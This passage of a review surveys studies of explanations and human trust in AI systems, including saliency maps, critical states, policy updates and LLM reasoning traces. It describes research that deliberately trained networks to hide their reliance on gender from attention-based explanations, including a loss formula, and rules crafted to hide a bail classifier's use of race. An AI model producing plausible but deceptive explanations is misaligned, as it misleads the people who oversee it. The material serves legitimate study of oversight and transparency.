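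In this experiment, the unfaithful highlights also looked strange, so the effects of faithfulness and plausibility are hard to separate. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) varied plausibility alone in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. They simulated a classifier of cats and dogs and drew the highlights by hand, so none were faithful. Some participants saw boxes around eyes, ears and whiskers. Others saw boxes on the background or on nondescript patches of fur, and a control group saw no boxes.

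Each participant reviewed 40 images, and the classifier got either 2 or 12 of them wrong. Participants who saw the odd boxes significantly underestimated its accuracy, although they could have judged it from the answers alone. An accurate agent might lose people's trust in the same way if its attribution maps look strange.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, found a similar effect with a self-driving car. They showed 232 people short videos of simulated drives in which the car always drove correctly, and analysed 24 of these drives. Each participant saw nine drives in three versions that differed only in the car's spoken and written explanation. In one drive, the accurate version said the car was braking for a pedestrian, which was true. Another version said it was braking for a cyclist, and the worst version also said the car was merging right.

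| Explanation | Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | Would rather rely on the car than take over |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.16 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.84 | 16% |

When the car's report of its action was wrong, confidence fell by about another half point if acting on that report would have caused an accident. Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that explanation errors lowered ratings of the driving itself, even though the driving was identical in all three versions.

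The lower ratings are too harsh for the driving that people saw. But a passenger who hears about a cyclist who isn't there may reasonably suspect that the car detects objects poorly and will therefore drive badly elsewhere. Whether the suspicion is right depends on whether the error came from the system that drives the car or from a separate one that writes the explanations. A strange saliency map is ambiguous in the same way, because the fault may lie in the agent or only in the method that made the map.

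The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because participants saw all three versions of each drive, which made the errors easy to notice. The study also had no badly driven version, so it can't show whether accurate explanations would have helped people recognise a bad driver.

### Plausible explanations that hide a flaw

An attractive explanation of a bad system is dangerous. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately created one. They asked 47 law students which facts a program should use when it advises judges on bail. The students objected most strongly to race and gender, and their top choices were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but ignored the students' top two choices.

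Forty-one of the students each saw either the classifier's real rules or one of three sets of simplified rules that imitated it. They then said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it:

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Imitation with both | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Imitation with neither | No | No | 70% |
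| Imitation with the record only | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but a gap between 9.1% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written reasons show that they mainly looked for race and gender in the rules.

The misleading rules still matched the classifier closely. All three imitations agreed with it on 97% to 99% of test cases, which Lakkaraju and Bastani call high *fidelity*. An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong features if two features always occur together. Suppose a Pac-Man agent turns around whenever the displayed score goes up by 10. The score goes up by 10 whenever Pac-Man eats a dot, so a rule about eating dots would predict the agent's moves just as well. Someone who saw only that rule would not expect the agent to fail when the display breaks.

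Another six students could ask for different explanations of the classifier, such as ones that separated defendants by race. Only one of them would have deployed it. This suggests people can find a hidden flaw if they can explore the system, though six people are too few to be sure.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) used highlights that are closer to a saliency map. Its networks predicted from a short biography whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Such a network gives each word an *attention weight*, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers often highlight words by these weights to explain a prediction.

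The team trained a network to keep the highlights off words that reveal gender, such as "she" or "Mr". If A is the total attention on those words, the network minimises

New loss = ordinary loss − λ log(1 − A)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Putting half the attention on gender words costs 0.69λ, and putting none there costs nothing. The network can still use gender, because it mixes information from neighbouring words before it assigns the weights. After training, attention on the gender words fell from about 50% to less than 0.1%, but accuracy stayed at about 96%. A network that never saw the gender words reached only 93%, so the retrained network was evidently still using them.

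Three graduate students then judged 50 predictions from each of three networks. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original highlights and none when they saw the retrained network's highlights. They rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, giving the original ones 3.00 out of 4 and the deceptive ones 2.67, so they found the deceptive highlights almost as believable.

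The third network came from an earlier method, and its highlights usually fell on a single uninformative word. The students gave these highlights the lowest possible rating, 1.00, but didn't suspect that gender had influenced any of the predictions. Strange highlights may warn people that something is wrong with the explanation without helping them find the flaw in the system. The study had three participants, so it shows that deception is possible but not how common it would be.

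### Explanations with no real content

An explanation may also raise trust just by being present. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

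Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given empty explanations and all ten given real ones. Strong agreement was more common with real explanations (six people) than with empty ones (three), so the empty ones may have increased trust slightly less.

The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. That difference could be due to chance, and the salad was not clearly a wrong choice. Eiband and colleagues suggest that future studies include a group with empty explanations, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent might be a map that always colours the area around Pac-Man.

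People may report more trust in a system without following it more often. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw plausible explanations that a language model had written based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer of them followed the AI than in the other half, and they were more critical of its performance, but they reported more trust in it.

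This result is shaky because only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also worked more slowly and guessed correctly more often before seeing any predictions (70% compared with 63%), so its members may have had less reason to follow the AI.

Research on language models has produced mixed results. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that deliberately unfaithful explanations lowered reported trust. But the study assumed that the model's ordinary explanations reflected its reasoning, so it didn't establish that they were more faithful.

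*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* measured *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Explanations and reasoning traces led people to accept more answers. False trust was lowest when people saw both the merits and demerits of an answer. A saliency map that showed evidence both for and against an action might help similarly, but the experiment didn't test saliency maps.

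### Cleaner maps from less accurate models

Legibility also affects reported trust. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared image classifiers given ordinary training, *adversarial training*, which uses images with small changes designed to cause errors, and adversarial training with an added layer that blurs the patterns inside the network. Ordinary training produced noisy maps, adversarial training produced sparser ones, and adversarial training with the blur produced maps that were sparse and more coherent.

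Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision rated maps for 20 images, ten from each of two standard collections. For each map, they rated from 1 to 5 whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table gives their average ratings beside the accuracy of the classifiers in the two collections:

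| Training | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90–91% | 5–10% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80–81% | 54–68% |
| Adversarial with blur | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80–81% | 54–67% |

The study measured how much the maps appealed to participants, who never had to decide whether a classification was right or which classifier was better. It therefore can't show whether their trust was well placed. Participants gave the least trust to maps from the classifier that was most accurate on ordinary images. The other two classifiers made about twice as many errors on those images but resisted attacks far better.

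Trust in the maps rose by more than a point on a 5-point scale, but their measured faithfulness changed little. On a test that removes the highlighted pixels and measures the damage, the maps scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 in one collection and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 in the other. Cleaner maps may still be useful, because people have to be able to read a map to learn from it.

### From classifiers to game-playing agents

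Of the experiments on people described above, only the Breakout survey used reinforcement learning agents. The others used classifiers, language models, a mock app, a simulated AI and a simulated car with scripted explanations. A literature search found no study that showed people faithful and unfaithful saliency maps of the same reinforcement learning agent.

The closest study is the Ms. Pac-Man experiment on GANterfactual-RL, in which Huber and colleagues compared counterfactual images from that method and an older one. The GANterfactual-RL images made the agents take the intended action more than twice as often as the older method's images did. People who saw the older images understood the agents somewhat better than people who saw no counterfactuals, although the researchers had expected those images to be misleading. People who saw the GANterfactual-RL images did better still (p = 0.038).

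The better images did not improve people's choices between agents (p = 0.876), and people were not significantly more satisfied with the images. This result is weak evidence about faithfulness, because the better images also changed fewer pixels and so may have been easier to read.

Some of the classifier results should carry over, because they are about how people judge explanations. Like the law students shown the bail classifier, someone looking at an agent's map can't see inside the network and has to judge the map by whether it makes sense. A plausible map could therefore hide a flaw in an agent too. The bail and biography studies show that this kind of deception is possible, but not how often it would happen by accident, since the researchers set out to deceive.

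The effects probably won't be the same size for agents, partly because plausibility is harder to judge in a game. The law students knew exactly which features they objected to. In Ms. Pac-Man, almost anything a map could highlight has some use, so a weak agent's map may look as sensible as a strong agent's. Faithful maps may therefore help people tell weak agents from strong ones less than faithful explanations help them do so with classifiers, except when the flaw is as obvious as the hint pixels.

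How easily people can see the system's mistakes also matters. Papenmeier and colleagues concluded that good explanations can't mislead people into trusting a bad classifier, but their bad classifier misclassified 97% of the tweets, which participants had just labelled themselves. A poor move in a game is much harder to recognise, so a plausible map might have more influence on a person who sees a single decision. Over a whole game, the viewer also sees lost lives and missed dots, which could outweigh the map's influence.

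An experimenter could test this with one strong and one weak agent. For each frame of the weak agent's play, the experimenter would also generate the map the strong agent would produce. Some viewers would see the weak agent's play with its own maps, and others would see the same play with the strong agent's maps. If both groups trusted the weak agent equally, its faithful maps would not have helped viewers notice its weakness. If the strong agent's maps raised trust, plausible maps would have hidden a weakness that the weak agent's own maps revealed. The experimenter would also need to show the strong agent's play with the weak agent's maps, to find out whether strange maps make viewers trust the strong agent less than they should.

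## Explanations that show behaviour, changes and limits

In the Ms. Pac-Man experiments, the scenes that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected and the videos of similar situations helped people more than saliency maps did. The scenes and videos let people watch the agent act and see what happened next. Other explanations show how an agent behaves when a mistake would have serious consequences, what an update has changed, or where the system is likely to fail.

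### Critical states

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing people what an agent does in *critical states*, where the outcome depends heavily on its next action, so that they can decide whether to use the agent and when to take over. A self-driving car is in a critical state when the car ahead brakes hard and it must react at once, but not when it is on an empty motorway, where slowing down slightly has no consequences.

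They describe two ways to find these states. One uses the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is high when the agent has no preference and low when it strongly prefers one action:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

If an agent gives each of four actions a 25% probability, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one action 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A state counts as critical if its entropy is below a chosen threshold. The method needs an agent that acts randomly when its choice of action matters little, so Huang and colleagues used a training method that rewards randomness as well as points.

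The other way, which they found more reliable, compares the best Q-value with the average:

C(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions

Unlike the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV formula, this formula works when the two best actions are equally good. If two of nine joystick moves are worth 40 points each and the other seven are worth 3 each, C = 40 − 101/9 ≈ 28.8, so the state counts as critical.

In the first experiment, 72 people judged an agent that played Pong. They agreed that two of six game positions were critical, both with the ball about to reach the paddle. Each person then saw either one of five hand-built sets of critical states or only a statement that the agent won 95% of its games. One set was correct, one left out a critical state, two included a harmless state (a mild and an obvious version of the error), and one showed the agent making a wrong move. Participants then said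 whether they would take over from the agent in each of the six positions.

The wrong move significantly lowered people's trust and their willingness to use the agent. Missing or harmless states did not.

People were worse at taking over in the right situations. They sensibly left the agent alone most of the time when the ball was far away. But almost half of those who had seen the agent handle critical positions correctly still took over in similar ones. People seem to have taken over mainly where a mistake would be serious, even if they had no reason to expect one. The experiment had only about 12 people per group, so it could have missed small or moderate effects of what people were shown.

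The second experiment used two trained agents that steered a car through slower traffic. One crashed about once every 700 time steps. The other, trained for less time, crashed about once every 640 steps and failed in some simple situations that the better agent handled. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each agent, its actions in random states, or one minute of its driving.

Participants then rated how likely they were to take over in seven critical situations. Those who had seen critical states said they were significantly more likely to take over from the weaker agent than from the better one (p = 0.001), while neither of the other groups showed this difference. The critical-states group also rated the better agent as more trustworthy, but not significantly. The main test combined all seven situations, so it shows that this group could tell the agents apart, but not that they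 would take over exactly where the weaker one would fail. They also gave lower takeover ratings for both agents than the other groups did, so seeing critical states may have raised trust in general as well as helping people tell the agents apart.

### Showing what an update changed

People may also need to revise their trust when an agent changes. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, then corrected its moves. The system offered whichever of a small set of trained policies best matched the corrections. The researchers warned participants that this update could make the agent worse.

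Over five rounds, the 280 people in the analysis saw different evidence about each update:

- The control group (69 people) learned only that the agent had changed.
- The same-board group (62) watched the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- The random-board group (76) watched both policies on a randomly chosen board.
- The contrast group (73) watched both on the board where their scores differed most.

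The researchers used average scores over 18 boards to decide whether an update was harmful. The contrast group judged 72.7% of harmful updates correctly, and the same-board group 42.0%. The same-board group was better at recognising improvements on the board it had seen (89.8% against 77.7%), so each group did better on the question that its scenes helped to answer.

The contrast group also ended up with the best agents, which averaged 9.77 points, significantly more than the random-board group's 9.02 and the control group's 8.11. The control group could not reject bad updates, so comparing the contrast group with the random-board group is a fairer test of the scenes.

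At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent should play for a bonus. Delegation was highest in the contrast group, but the difference was significant only against random boards (p = 0.02). The one-sided tests against the same-board and control groups gave p = 0.068 and 0.078. More delegation isn't necessarily better, since participants on average thought they could play better than the agent. More encouragingly, people in the contrast group who delegated had better agents than those who did not (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference.

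Choosing the most contrasting board can mislead, too. Suppose an updated agent scores 1 point lower on each of 17 boards but 10 points higher on the only other board. The updated agent is worse on average, but the contrasting scene would show the new policy winning by 10 points. The method also needs a correct scoring rule and a simulator to find the board. Someone who has both could tell the user which policy scores higher, although the scenes may help users who want to judge the behaviour for themselves.

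### Warnings about limits and experience of errors

Ventura and colleagues tested whether warnings or experience would calibrate trust in a skin-lesion classifier. Each of the 418 UK participants judged 15 predictions. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map, so the experiment can't show whether the map itself helped.

Beforehand, four groups of participants saw either no examples, two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result. The researchers also assigned each participant to one of five sets of cases, which differed in the number and kinds of errors the classifier made.

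On average, the package accounted for 30.6% of the variation in how well people's case-by-case trust matched the classifier's performance. The introductory information added only 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants seem to have noticed the quality of the predictions they saw.

But packages could explain much of this variation even if nobody's trust changed, because calibration here is the distance between a person's trust and the performance in that person's package. If everyone rated every case at 70 out of 100, they would be 20 points off in a package with 90% accuracy and 10 points off in one with 60%. The package and the information had similar influence on the trust ratings themselves, which are a better guide to what changed trust. The package explained 6.4% of the variation in those ratings and the information added 5.4%. Neither had a significant effect on a general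 trust questionnaire.

The warning did not make people more cautious. People who received it gave an average trust rating of 73, compared with 67 among those who saw no examples. The warned group did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning, so the examples may account for part of the increase. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but they could not reliably estimate how it changed over time.

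### Explanations during teamwork

An agent can also tell the person working beside it what it is about to do. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. One part of the agent picked a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another part carried it out. The explanations came directly from the chosen subtask, so they reflected the agent's decision at that moment.

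Thirty-eight people played four short sessions with text explanations, the same explanations as speech, or no explanations. The average score was 114 with explanations and 125 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Scores rose faster from session to session with explanations, but this was not significant either. The experiment was too small to detect moderate effects, and most participants were experienced gamers who may have needed little help.

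The agent chose a new subtask at every time step and often abandoned the one it had just announced. One participant said the agent "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B ...". People who heard the announcements rated their bond with the agent at 3.23 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for text and 4.65 for no explanation. This result is more tentative than its p-value of 0.003 suggests, because Fernandes and Sardinha had reported no significant effects on such ratings in their conference abstract. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly.

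### Agents built on language models

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that moved balls between rooms. The plans came from a conventional planning program, which was always right, and the language model GPT-4o, which was right half the time. Before learning whether a plan was correct, people rated their trust at 5.68 out of 7 for the conventional program and 3.97 for GPT-4o. Afterwards the ratings were 6.27 and 3.85, so the gap grew from 1.71 points to 2.42.

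Explanations did not significantly change trust in the language model. This may have been appropriate, because the model was right equally often with and without them. People correctly accepted or rejected more plans with explanations (1.76 out of 2, against 1.52), but the researchers had written the explanations to include whether the plan was correct. People read these explanations before deciding, whereas in the comparison condition they decided before learning the answer. The gain therefore doesn't show that explanations of the model's reasoning would help.

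Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed reliance in a more natural setting. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed teams with language-model agents in two tournaments. Teams could stop an agent from answering on their behalf, and its recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they did. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points this way, although only 9% of these decisions came at the best possible moment.

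On other questions, teams gave their own answer, saw the answers and explanations of two agents, and could then change their answer. They cited agreement with the agents in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0% and the agents' explanations in 4.4%. They tended to choose explanations containing quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right.

When the agents disagreed, the share of cases in which teams chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Seeing the agents succeed and fail may have taught the teams which agent to trust. But this was not a controlled experiment, and the questions had different themes in each game, so the improvement could have other causes.

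A search for experiments from 2026 found none that gave people feature attributions for a language-model agent and measured calibration. Several tested *reasoning traces*, the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* did so with exam problems that its 125 participants would have struggled to solve themselves. The model's answers were right half the time. The last column of the table is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

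| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The abstract of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* calls reasoning traces "persuasive but not informative", but these figures don't support that. With traces, people accepted more right answers and almost the same number of wrong ones, so traces helped them tell right answers from wrong about as well as arguments for and against did. People accepted fewer wrong answers with arguments for and against than with traces. Each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so even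 the gains over showing no explanation could be due to chance.

The format people like best may not be the most useful. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, presented reasoning in six formats to 50 people and planted errors in some of it. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also produced more false alarms, and participants trusted them highly but were less willing to check them.

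Records of an agent's actions have similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. In the last of its three studies, a new display helped 12 people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent if they had used the new display. Participants who accepted wrong answers often justified this by saying that the agent's process was "reasonable". A reasonable process can still contain a wrong step, so the record has to help people check individual steps.

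### Do these methods work by showing competence?

Critical states, contrasting scenes and a history of right and wrong answers all show what an agent did in situations where people can judge the result. The simplest explanation for their success is that they give direct evidence of competence, which saliency maps do not.

The Pong experiment partly tests whether people judge an agent by its competence or by its priorities. Its sets of critical states showed both what the agent did and which situations it treated as important. If people had relied mainly on the agent's priorities, sets that omitted critical states or included harmless ones should have lowered their trust. Instead, they reacted strongly only to a wrong move, as one would expect if they were judging competence.

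The choice of scenes matters, because random scenes did worse in both the driving and the policy-update experiments. If a weak agent behaves differently from a strong one in one situation out of 50, ten random scenes have only an 18% chance of including such a situation (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Explanations can also help without showing any record of performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law-school admission test with a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its predictions got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right. The group with explanations accepted more correct predictions and recovered from more wrong ones, although it still recovered from fewer than half of the model's errors. People can check an argument about a written question against the question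 itself. Explanations may therefore more generally need to give people evidence they can check, and a game-playing agent's results are easier to check than its use of pixels.

Experiments with classifiers have had similar results. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which people received either saliency explanations or similar examples. Only the examples improved overall performance. In one study, people with saliency explanations did worse than the control group.

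None of these experiments compared critical states or contrasting scenes with saliency maps for the same agent. Researchers could make that comparison and add a group that sees the same scenes cut off before the result. If the scenes work by showing how competent the agent is, cutting them short should remove most of the benefit, unless viewers know the game well enough to judge a move without seeing its result.

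### Agents that succeed for the wrong reason

The hint-pixel agent in Breakout is a serious objection to relying on behaviour alone, because the researchers couldn't distinguish it from the sound agent by watching it play. Bayes' rule shows why more scenes of ordinary play would not help:

Odds that the agent is sound, after watching = odds before watching × P(behaviour | sound) / P(behaviour | flawed)

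If sound and flawed agents behave alike in every scene, the two probabilities are equal and the odds don't change. Choosing scenes more cleverly doesn't help, because every scene still comes from a game in which the hints work.

Critical states could sometimes help, because an agent's Q-values may reveal strange priorities even when it acts correctly. Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs well but has the wrong critical states, though they suspect that such a policy will fail in situations outside its training. The hint-pixel agent would probably pass even this check, because it copied an expert and its critical states could therefore look sensible.

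People can also misjudge an agent when its work only looks successful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent designed to make occasional errors. Participants readily noticed errors that made the automatic checks fail. They often missed errors that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the error, and others saw evidence of the error but misinterpreted it.

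An agent's behaviour can expose a hidden flaw if someone changes the conditions. Suppose that with the hint pixels blanked out, a sound agent would still play well 90% of the time and a flawed one 10% of the time. A viewer who starts with even odds and sees the agent play well should then be 90% sure that it is sound. But someone has to think of blanking out those pixels, among thousands of possible changes to the screen. A saliency map that highlights the hints suggests which change to try, so using the map with the behavioural test can expose a flaw that neither would reliably expose alone.
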